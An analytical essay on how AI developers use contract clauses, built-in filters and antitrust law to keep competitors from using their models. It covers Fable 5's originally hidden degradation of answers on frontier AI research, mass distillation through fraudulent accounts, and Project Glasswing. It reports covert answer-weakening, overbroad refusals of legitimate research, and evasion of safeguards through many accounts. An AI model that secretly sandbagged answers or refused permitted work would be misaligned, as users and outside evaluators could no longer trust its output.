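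A provider that won a lawsuit might still recover little. Anthropic's terms cap damages for both sides, so a business customer that spent $500,000 on Claude's outputs and trained a successful competitor on them would owe at most another $500,000 for the breach, and Anthropic could not claim lost profits. A court might set the cap aside for some kinds of deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI's terms allowed it to claim lost profits from customers who broke its restrictions, but still limited total damages to a year's fees except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which could well include deliberately distilling a model.

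Anthropic relies on injunctions to enforce its terms against individuals. Users agree in the consumer terms that breaking the rules would cause irreparable harm, and waive any demand for proof of actual damage. A laboratory buying access for its staff would normally come under the business terms, which have no such provision.

None of this helps a rival that wants to keep using the model. The provider can close the account without a ruling on copyright or pre-emption, and the customer must then bring the case. Even if a tribunal struck out the competing-use clause, Anthropic's terms provide that the rest of the contract survives, including the right to terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice. The former customer would have a good defence if Anthropic sued it for building a competitor, but it would still have no access.

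An access duty would therefore have to limit the provider's power to end or refuse supply. Declaring competing-use clauses void would protect customers from claims for damages and might make some of them more willing to use the models in ways the clauses forbid, but it would not be enough. Whether competition law already limits the provider's power over supply is a separate question from whether the clauses are valid contract terms.

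### Distillation and the limits of closing accounts

Closing an account works only if the provider knows who is behind it, and it does not retrieve outputs already collected. OpenAI's staff were easy to identify, but someone who wants outputs in bulk can spread the requests over many accounts, use false names or buy through resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach.

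Anthropic can require business customers to verify who they are and how they use the service. It also built Fable 5 with technical limits on distillation and AI research, which work without anyone having to prove a breach. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about distillation attempts. This may help one provider recognise a harmless-looking pattern of requests that another has already seen.

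This cooperation makes exclusion more effective. A laboratory that loses access to Claude can still use Gemini or GPT, which weakens the threat of exclusion by any one supplier. A rival that uses the models openly keeps those alternatives if the companies share only technical signs of mass collection. But if they shared the names of customers they regard as competitors, the rival could lose access to all three models through a single decision.

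The BLADE Act, a bill that would penalise distillation, would further strengthen the developers' position. A statutory penalty would not depend on copyright in the outputs and need not depend on a contract, so it could fill the gaps that Henderson and Lemley identify. They would themselves prefer legislation to private terms as a way to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. The effect on ordinary customers would depend largely on how the law defines distillation. They would be unaffected if it covered only mass collection through false accounts, but a broad definition could make it an offence, rather than a breach of contract, to train a small model on a few thousand purchased answers.

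Such a law would also have to be compatible with any later duty to provide access to models. A rival that obtained a model under a court order might want to train on its outputs. Unless the legislation made an exception, the rival could be penalised for doing so even though it had a right to use the model.

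## Limits on AI research built into Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with built-in limits that enforced part of the company's competing-use clause. Customers would get less help with frontier AI development than Anthropic's own researchers.

### The original limit

Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed only the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of them took effect.

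Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, quotes the first version in full. That version covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLMs are large language models, such as Fable). When Anthropic's system detected such a request, Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be notified. Anthropic said it could make the answers less effective by altering the instructions that reach the model, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it writes, or adding a small set of extra weights trained to change its behaviour.

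Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would weaken its responses to roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic.

The company said it built in the limits partly because it worried about speeding up less careful developers, although it admitted it was unsure how severe this danger was. It also said a technical limit would work even against the people most willing to break its terms.

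The safety reason was weaker in June than it is now. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. A rival might still have gained something from the model, but Anthropic acted months before it thought it was close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Secrecy and the reversal

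Within hours of the release, researchers and policy experts were attacking the policy on social media. They complained that Anthropic was weakening answers in secret and, separately, that it was withholding the ability at all.

The secrecy affected many more people than the limit did. Anyone who got a poor answer about training code had to wonder whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. A researcher benchmarking Fable on such tasks might have measured the weakened version without knowing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that users cannot report errors that are hidden from them. Anthropic had used such reports to help make earlier filters more accurate. If users didn't report errors, it could also have widened the limit without outsiders noticing.

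Anthropic's own system card assessed the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other large AI companies. Those companies would have found it hard to tell such a model from one that Anthropic had deliberately made less useful to them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the company would have needed longer to make one robust. With a hidden one, it could target requests more narrowly, release Fable sooner and catch very few harmless requests by mistake (false positives). Hiding a safeguard does have a security benefit, since attackers learn less when they cannot tell whether a defence has worked. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic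 did not use the same method against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the stakes seem higher. Also, no one outside the company could check its claim about false positives.

Late on June 10, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible, and a spokesperson apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that already handled flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology, and users would see each switch. The spokesperson warned that there might also be more false positives. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported a likely false positive, a switch to Opus 4.8 during a check of the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

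The limit itself remained. A manager at Anthropic had told Fortune that Fable performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8. On the covered tasks, customers lost any benefit from that improvement, while Anthropic's staff kept it. The rewritten passage in the system card omits the 0.03% estimate, presumably because Anthropic had made it for the narrower hidden version.

### The case against withholding

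Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was among the angriest critics, but his argument was mostly about secrecy and trust. In his Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter requests, but asked why it had not used a visible classifier for AI research as it had for biology. Anthropic adopted one within two days. Lambert welcomed the change, though he thought it did not fully restore trust.

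Lambert still objected that the limit protected Anthropic's lead at the expense of people outside the big companies who study AI and explain it to others. He considers that work important for safety, so it did not reassure him that few users were affected. He concluded that researchers need open models they can trust, modify and control.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more concerned with Anthropic's credibility. He wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies had exaggerated safety risks to justify behaving like monopolists. Some of Anthropic's own wording supports his point. The table of contents of the June system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, attributes refusals in cybersecurity and biology to the harm a request could enable, but attributes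 refusals in this category to the possibility that a request could help develop competing models, which the commercial terms restrict.

A company can have both a commercial motive and a sincere safety concern. But the wording shows that Anthropic treats the filter as a way to enforce its contract, which would make it harder to defend the filter before a court or regulator purely as a safety measure.

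Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, criticised Anthropic's use of the model. He argued that if the leading laboratory uses its best model for frontier research and hinders everyone else who tries, the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggested instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access to it.

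The frontier could still advance under this proposal, although Howard thought it would stop by definition. A rival using the top model could build a better one, and the former leader could continue with weaker tools. The ban would then apply to the new leader. The proposal would probably narrow the gap between laboratories and might slow the leader down, but someone would have to rank the models and check what each company did internally. A legislature could adopt either the proposal's access duty or its restriction on internal deployment without the other.

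Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, accepted Fable's limits on hacking and biological weapons but not its limit on AI research. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the paper in which Google Brain introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding the use of its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding searches by people building a rival search engine. The comparison shows how unusual it would be for the supplier of such a general tool to exclude competitors. But it does not address Anthropic's main claim, which Ng found hollow, that a rival's product might be dangerous to people who never bought it.

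Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, feared the limit would harm AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The limit as Anthropic described it did not cover medical AI, although Fable's separate biology filter initially sent most biology questions to the weaker model. Neyshabur also argued more broadly that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows science.

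Anthropic's position was consistent with its statements on slowing AI development. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an essay in which the company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that it would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up. Withholding help from those developers serves the same aim, but the limit applies equally to careful rivals and universities.

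### Where frontier development begins

The filter and the competing-use clause cover different people. A start-up building a competing coding tool may break the clause without triggering the filter, while a university group that competes with nobody can trigger the filter by asking for help with training code. Anthropic's assurance that most AI research would be unaffected gives little reassurance to people who study how to train models.

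Much safety research is of this kind. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions work on making models safer during pretraining and post-training, and on understanding what happens inside them. Its author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the original limit, and almost none could tell, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. To test whether a model becomes safer when its training data contains no dangerous chemistry, a group has to build a pretraining pipeline, which was the first example on Anthropic's list.

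That group differs from a frontier developer mainly in the size of its training runs and the reason for them. A filter applied to requests can't reliably detect either. Researchers often test methods on small models before anyone uses them on large ones, and the same code can work for both. Users can also falsely claim to be doing safety research. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know who they are and what computers they have, as well as what they typed.

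Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the filter checks files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's question. A researcher with a folder full of distributed-training code might therefore trigger it with a routine request.

Customers also pay for mistaken refusals. To deter people from testing the safeguards at scale, Anthropic charges for requests it refuses in this category, even if Fable has written nothing. At Fable 5.2's list price, a refused request containing 500,000 tokens of code costs $4. The company justifies the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, false positives were rarest in the categories where it applies, but the help page gives no rate. Even if the rate is low across all customers, it could be high among academic groups that train models.

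### The limit since June

Fable 5's AI research filter remained in place after the government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on July 1. The help page on Fable, which also covers the version released in November, confirms that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all still have the filter.

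Anthropic's examples have changed. The page lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels (small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. It doesn't mention pretraining pipelines, but the list only gives examples, so the omission does not show that Anthropic now allows such work.

Flagged AI research requests now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes as better than Opus 4.8 in all areas. Opus 5 has no such filter, so nothing technical prevents anyone from using it for frontier development, although the contract still forbids rivals to do so. Opus 5.5, a newer model in the same line, has the filter and also sends flagged requests to Opus 5.

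The restriction has therefore spread beyond the Fable models, while the best unrestricted model has improved. If Anthropic continues this pattern, outsiders will get better help with AI research over time but will stay behind its own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, already compared new models with Opus 5, so outsiders doing the covered work in December were relying on a model at least three months old.

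*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's biology filter in August so that it blocked about 85% fewer requests. Anthropic has not announced a comparable cut for AI research, or a verification programme like those it has for biology and cybersecurity. The Fable help page mentions plans for wider access only in those two fields. A researcher whom the filter stops by mistake can send feedback, rephrase the request or use the weaker model.

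A trusted-access scheme for AI research would be a good test of Anthropic's reasons. If its main worry is developers without adequate safeguards, it could set a safety standard and lift the filter for those that meet it, including academic groups and careful rivals. The vetting would be difficult, but Anthropic already vets people who want help with biology that could contribute to weapons. If it refused even rivals that met the standard, the commercial reason would look more important. Anthropic could still answer that faster research is risky whoever does it, but that argument would also apply to its own research.

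### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google forbid the same work by contract, but it is less clear whether they also filter requests for it. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Its example was a user who was briefly switched to Opus 4.8 after asking what protein is, which is not evidence of how GPT or Gemini would respond to a request for distributed-training code.

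Many AI researchers use these models every day, so they would easily notice a visible refusal. Hidden weakening would be much harder to detect. The public learned about Fable's hidden limit because Anthropic disclosed it, and a similar limit that a company didn't disclose might go unnoticed for some time. To check for one, an outside tester would need to run the same tasks on the model with and without the suspected limit, and only the developer could supply both versions.

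## United States antitrust law on refusing to supply a competitor

In the United States, a developer that loses access to a rival's model could sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolising a market or attempting to do so. Having a monopoly is lawful in itself, so the plaintiff must prove both that the defendant has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out competitors instead of offering a better product. American courts seldom accept a refusal to deal, a company's decision not to supply another, as proof that the defendant shut out competitors in this way.

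### The freedom to choose customers, and its exceptions

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a private business's right to decide whom it deals with, provided it has no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly. The Court confirmed in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) that even monopolists generally have this freedom. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion gave three reasons. Forcing a company to share the source of its advantage reduces its incentive to invest in one and its rivals' incentive to build their own. Judges would also have to set the price, quantity and terms of each forced sale, a task they are poorly equipped for. Finally, requiring competitors to negotiate with each other may lead them to collude.

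One of the few exceptions comes from *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail sold electricity to the public in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its local franchises expired, some towns wanted to run their own systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power to them over its transmission lines. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that this was monopolisation. No engineering problem prevented Otter Tail from supplying the towns or carrying the power, and the Court concluded that it had refused solely to protect its monopoly. The decree required it to do both. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the case applies. In teaching notes for Yale Law School, Collins (2014) says only that discriminatory refusals are "perhaps" an exception.

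In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket. The larger company repeatedly demanded a bigger share of the proceeds, then cancelled the ticket. It also refused when the smaller company in effect offered to buy its tickets at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the larger company. That company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement and turned away a customer willing to pay full price, so the jury could infer that it had given up income to weaken its competitor.

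Lower courts developed a separate rule for an essential facility, an input that rivals cannot compete without and cannot reasonably reproduce. Its leading statement comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance service but could reach its customers only through AT&T's local telephone networks, and AT&T had refused it some of the connections it needed. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that this was unlawful. It held that a plaintiff must prove four things:

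1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

This test does not require the two companies to have dealt with each other before, or the monopolist to have given up profit. It would therefore help a rival seeking a model that nobody has sold, if courts still applied it generously.

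### How *Trinko* and later cases narrowed the exceptions

A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. A New York law firm that bought local service from one of those competitors sued Verizon for filling competitors' orders late or not at all. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim. Because Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, the Court could not infer its motives from its past conduct. The Court also found Verizon's reluctance to sell at a regulated, cost-based price less suspicious than a refusal to sell at full retail price.

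More fundamentally, the Court said, Aspen's lift tickets and Otter Tail's transmission service were already on sale to others. But the network elements that Verizon had to lease existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to design new systems to make them available. The Court said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. It added that the doctrine would in any case be useless where a regulator could already compel access. A future statute giving a regulator that power over AI models could therefore weaken an essential-facilities claim.

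Appeals courts have since read *Aspen Skiing* narrowly. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had shared some Windows 95 interfaces with other software companies and then withdrawn them, to the disadvantage of Novell's word processor. Microsoft won despite the earlier dealing, because Novell had not shown that it gave up short-term profits in a way that made sense only as a means of excluding a competitor. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its patents to rival chipmakers. For the *Aspen Skiing* exception to apply there, a company must:

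- end a voluntary and profitable course of dealing;
- have no conceivable purpose except to sacrifice short-term benefits for higher profits from excluding competition;
- withhold a product it already sells to similar customers.

This is the test that a suit against Anthropic or OpenAI in their home state would probably have to meet.

The closest precedent for a competing-use clause is *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2023 decision by the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). Facebook let outside developers connect their apps to its network through APIs. From 2013 to 2018, it barred them from using these connections to promote, or send user data to, any product that replicated a core Facebook product "without our permission". Forty-six states and two other jurisdictions argued that this protected Facebook's monopoly. The court treated the policy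 as a refusal to help competitors and found no violation.

Anthropic's competing-use clause works similarly, and it too allows exceptions with permission. The D.C. Circuit also held that deliberately giving rivals worse service is a form of refusing to deal on the terms they want. On that reasoning, Fable's filter on AI research is as lawful as refusing the requests outright.

The court's reasoning about the number of apps affected fits AI less well. It called the seven apps that Facebook had allegedly cut off "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 10 million apps and websites connected to Facebook. Anthropic has also cut off very few companies, but in a market with only three or four serious competitors, excluding one could matter more than excluding thousands of ordinary customers.

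### When the supplier attaches a condition

Courts may be stricter when a supplier will sell only to buyers who agree not to compete with it or deal with its competitors. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. Nearly every family in the town read the paper, so businesses had good reason to stop advertising on the radio, and the Supreme Court held that the paper was attempting to monopolise. *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the U.S. Department of Justice withdrew in 2009, explains the distinction: courts should judge such a condition by what it leads buyers to do. Courts also avoid much of the difficulty of forced sharing, because they can strike out the condition without setting a price.

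A lawsuit against LinkedIn shows how much the framing of a claim can matter. Subscribers to its premium service accused it of monopolising professional social networking. Their first complaint relied partly on LinkedIn's failure to share its data, and Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed it in March 2023 (A&O Shearman, *Northern District Of California Dismisses Class Action Suit Against Social Networking Company*, 2023). The subscribers then alleged that LinkedIn had given selected partners data through private APIs in return for promises not to compete, and the same judge let that claim proceed (*Todd Crowder, et al. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, 2024).

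The judge assumed in his ruling that the allegation was true, and added in a footnote that the contracts LinkedIn had produced did not seem to contain an outright promise not to compete. The parties later agreed to a settlement that would have stopped LinkedIn from enforcing certain noncompetition terms for three years. According to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn, Plaintiffs Denied Settlement in Monopolization Lawsuit* (2025), the judge rejected it, partly because of the three-year limit. The case continues, and PYMNTS's *Judge Allows Depositions of LinkedIn Leaders in Antitrust Case* (2026) reports that he allowed the subscribers' lawyers to question senior executives under oath.

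*Crowder* would help a customer whose contract barred it from competing at all. Anthropic's clause is narrower, at least as worded, because a customer may still build a rival product with Gemini or with its own staff. The clause is therefore more like Facebook's policy than the newspaper's. However, a company that uses Claude throughout its business may find it hard to keep Claude out of one project.

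Anthropic's conduct would be closer to that in *Lorain Journal* if it sold Claude only to customers who stopped buying GPT. Refusing all service to companies that develop competing models, whatever they wanted Claude for, is harder to classify. A plaintiff could argue that this makes not competing a condition of purchase, but a court following the Facebook decision might well treat it as an ordinary refusal to supply rivals. Cursor's reported statement to xAI about Anthropic's policy towards major competitors would be relevant evidence.

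### Whether any developer has monopoly power

All these claims against a single company depend on its power in some market, and courts usually start with its market share. In the *Alcoa* case (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. The Ninth Circuit generally looks for about 65%. It has accepted 44% for a claim of attempted monopolisation, but only if new companies would find it hard to enter the market and existing competitors could not expand.

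Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers, well below 65%. OpenAI had 27% and Google 21%, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Those shares may be out of date. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, overtaking OpenAI's. This growth suggests that the 2025 estimates no longer hold, although the revenue figure does not translate directly into a market share because it covers different kinds of customers and leaves out Google's sales.

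Even a higher market share might not prove lasting power. OpenAI led this market before Anthropic overtook it, which suggests that customers can switch. Brookings argues that a refusal hurts a rival badly only if the rival has no other supplier, and notes that the jump in coding ability around the start of 2026 appeared in the newest models from all three leading companies. Three companies that separately refuse to supply the same rival do not count as one monopolist under section 2.

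A plaintiff would therefore want to define a narrower market, perhaps for models that can do a substantial part of AI research. Courts have been sceptical of narrow markets when technology is changing quickly. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The agency has appealed, and business groups oppose the appeal (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

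Open-weight models help the defence less than closed rivals do, because courts ask whether buyers treat products as reasonably interchangeable. Many companies that build applications can substitute open-weight models for closed ones. Brookings quotes the investor Martin Casado as seeing an "80% chance" that start-ups approaching his firm use a Chinese open-source model. But if AI laboratories pay thousands of dollars per researcher per day for the newest closed models when they could run an older open one for far less, the open one is probably not a close substitute for research.

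For now, competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably defeat a monopoly claim. That could change if one of them gained a large, lasting lead in research ability. The claim would be much more plausible if open-weight models were the only alternative left.

A model that its owner never sells has no market share, so the plaintiff would need to show monopoly power in a market where the model helps its owner compete, such as the sale of AI models to businesses. A developer with 40% of those sales and a far better model in internal use would not yet have a monopoly in that market. The plaintiff could instead allege attempted monopolisation, but would have to prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Antitrust law is meant to encourage companies to compete by using better tools to make better products.

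### A lost supply and a model never sold

Suppose that a plaintiff did prove monopoly power. Its chances would then depend heavily on whether the developer had supplied it before.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's paid API access to Claude in August 2025, which resembles the end of the joint ski ticket. But Anthropic could argue that the competing-use clause limited the earlier dealing to ordinary use, so it had never agreed to supply Claude for building rival models. The Justice Department warned in its 2008 report that punishing companies for ending a relationship could discourage them from starting one.

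If a developer has never sold a model, a rival has no earlier dealing to rely on, and *Trinko* directly supports the developer. A model used only by the developer's staff is more like Verizon's internal systems in that case. The developer's position is weaker once it sells the model to some outsiders. Otter Tail lost partly because it already provided the same service to other customers, and a rival could make that argument about any model offered to selected partners.

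How much profit a developer sacrifices by refusing to supply a rival depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. Suppose a rival spends $1 million a month on the API, and serving its requests costs the developer $400,000. If the developer has spare capacity, it loses $600,000 a month in profit by ending the service. If capacity is short and another customer would pay the same price for it, the developer loses nothing. Anthropic said it was short of capacity when it cut off Windsurf. If a model is reserved for internal use, the developer could point to the value of the research its staff do with the same chips, so a court would find it hard to identify any sacrifice.

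Restoring a customer's lost access would be relatively easy for a court to order. The developer could turn the account back on, and it publishes prices that the court could adopt. Some experts at the hearings behind the Justice Department's report suggested that sales to other companies could serve as a price benchmark. Even so, the court might have to decide every few months whether the order covered a new version or allowed a new filter. An order to hand over weights or training methods, which have no published price, would need far more supervision. The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* against duties that require judges to act as day-to-day regulators.

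The developer would then have to justify its refusal on business grounds. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court said that the right to refuse competitors depends on legitimate competitive reasons. Protection against distillation, a shortage of chips or a specific security risk could all qualify. The plaintiff may answer that the stated reason is a pretext. When Kodak's case returned to the lower courts, a jury rejected its reasons for withholding replacement parts from independent repair companies, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would cite the system card's commercial wording about the limits on AI research. But under *Qualcomm* the plaintiff would have to rule out every other conceivable purpose, and a sincere concern about distillation or safety could defeat the claim.

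An essential-facilities claim would avoid the questions of prior dealing and lost profit, but would probably fail because competitors could develop their own models. OpenAI has its own research-accelerating models, and a well-funded laboratory might train an equivalent of today's best one in a year or two. A laboratory without the money or know-how would have a better argument, though high cost alone does not make a facility impossible to reproduce. Reed Smith's *hiQ Labs Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2020) describes a suit by a data company that LinkedIn had blocked from collecting members' profiles. The court found the company's refusal-to-deal and essential-facilities claims implausible as pleaded, but allowed the company to try again.

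### Joint refusals and Project Glasswing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not anyone has a monopoly. It is also easier to enforce against a group that excludes an outsider because, as the Supreme Court noted in *Trinko*, a judge can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms. The essential-facilities doctrine grew out of such a case, *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), in which a group of railroads controlled the facilities for crossing the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Court let them keep their association on condition that other railroads could join or use the facilities on comparable terms.

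In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers did. Members of this scheme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing risked breaking section 1. More than 40 companies were exchanging technical information and best practices, which might help them align their conduct in the market. They might also be jointly refusing to deal. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while companies with competing products could not, and CrowdStrike had an advantage over smaller security firms outside the group.

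The charge of a joint refusal depends on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone selected them, each agreement is between a supplier and a customer, and the law on refusals by a single company largely applies. A plaintiff would need evidence that members had agreed with Anthropic, or with one another, to keep competitors out, and Singh offers none. Even with such evidence, a court might not condemn the agreement automatically, because in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) the Supreme Court reserved that treatment mainly for groups with market power or exclusive control of something essential to competition. Early access to Mythos might have been essential in this sense for a few months.

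The security purpose would count in Glasswing's favour. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, published a month before the scheme began, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most collaborations under the "rule of reason". He also cites a 2015 statute that exempts sharing cyber-threat information from antitrust law. That exemption could protect much of the information members share about vulnerabilities, but not necessarily an agreement about who could use the model.

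In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor defended limited access on practical grounds, calling Glasswing "really necessary". Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic also relaxed the secrecy by letting members share their findings with other companies, regulators and the public. This answered part of Singh's complaint about information, but most outsiders could not run a Mythos-class model until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

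Singh wanted the scheme to continue and proposed that its members ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter would not rule out a later lawsuit, but it could set limits on how long access stayed exclusive and on members' use of the model to improve their commercial products.

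If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to cut off the same competitor, their agreement would be much harder to defend than Glasswing. They could not defend it by arguing that competition in AI is itself dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Developers could still share evidence of fraudulent accounts or mass distillation if each decided for itself whom to serve.

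### Sharing as a remedy: the Google search case

Courts can more readily order a company to share with competitors after finding that it broke the law in some other way. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, browser companies and others to make its search engine the exclusive default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search-index and user data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results. The judgment lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

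The government justified the data sharing by linking it to the violation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the exclusive contracts denied rivals the user queries they needed to compete effectively. Sharing the data would give back some of what they had lost. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, argues in a brief supporting Google's appeal that the sharing duties have no causal connection to the contracts.

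The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to hand over any data. A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for who counted as a competitor. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google has since complained to the trial court that enforcers are demanding more than the order requires.

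The appeal remains undecided. Google is challenging the finding of liability and the remedies, while the government and the states want the court to reconsider whether to ban Google's payments for placement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, defends the data-sharing order and the inclusion of some generative AI products in the remedies. The brief lists oral argument as not yet scheduled, but Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as soon as December 9.

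In a separate case about online advertising, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its ad-placement technology but refused to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In both cases, the government wanted a break-up, but the judge chose to open up part of the business instead.

An AI developer could face a similar order if it unlawfully protected a monopoly, for example by making cloud companies promise not to host rivals' models. A court might then require the developer to give those rivals API access or some of the usage data they had lost the chance to collect. Ordering it to hand over model weights would be harder to justify, unless the plaintiff showed that the unlawful contracts had helped produce the model or that rivals could not recover without it.

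Such an order might also come too late. The government sued Google in October 2020, and more than five and a half years later competitors were still waiting for the data. A rival that lost access to a model could ask for an injunction while its case was pending, but it would have to show it was likely to win. Without an injunction, it would have to wait for judgment, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. An order would then be of little use unless it also covered the developer's later models.

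## European competition law and the Digital Markets Act

A laboratory that lost access to a rival's model would have a somewhat better case in Europe than in the United States. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. A dominant company can commit an abuse by refusing to supply a competitor, even if it gave up no profit by refusing and had never supplied that competitor.

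Dominance is also easier to prove than monopoly power. European courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, has said that dominance is unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's estimated 40% share of business customers at the end of 2025 would be borderline. The Commission would still have to show that Anthropic had lasting power over customers and rivals, and it is doubtful that Anthropic has such power while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models.

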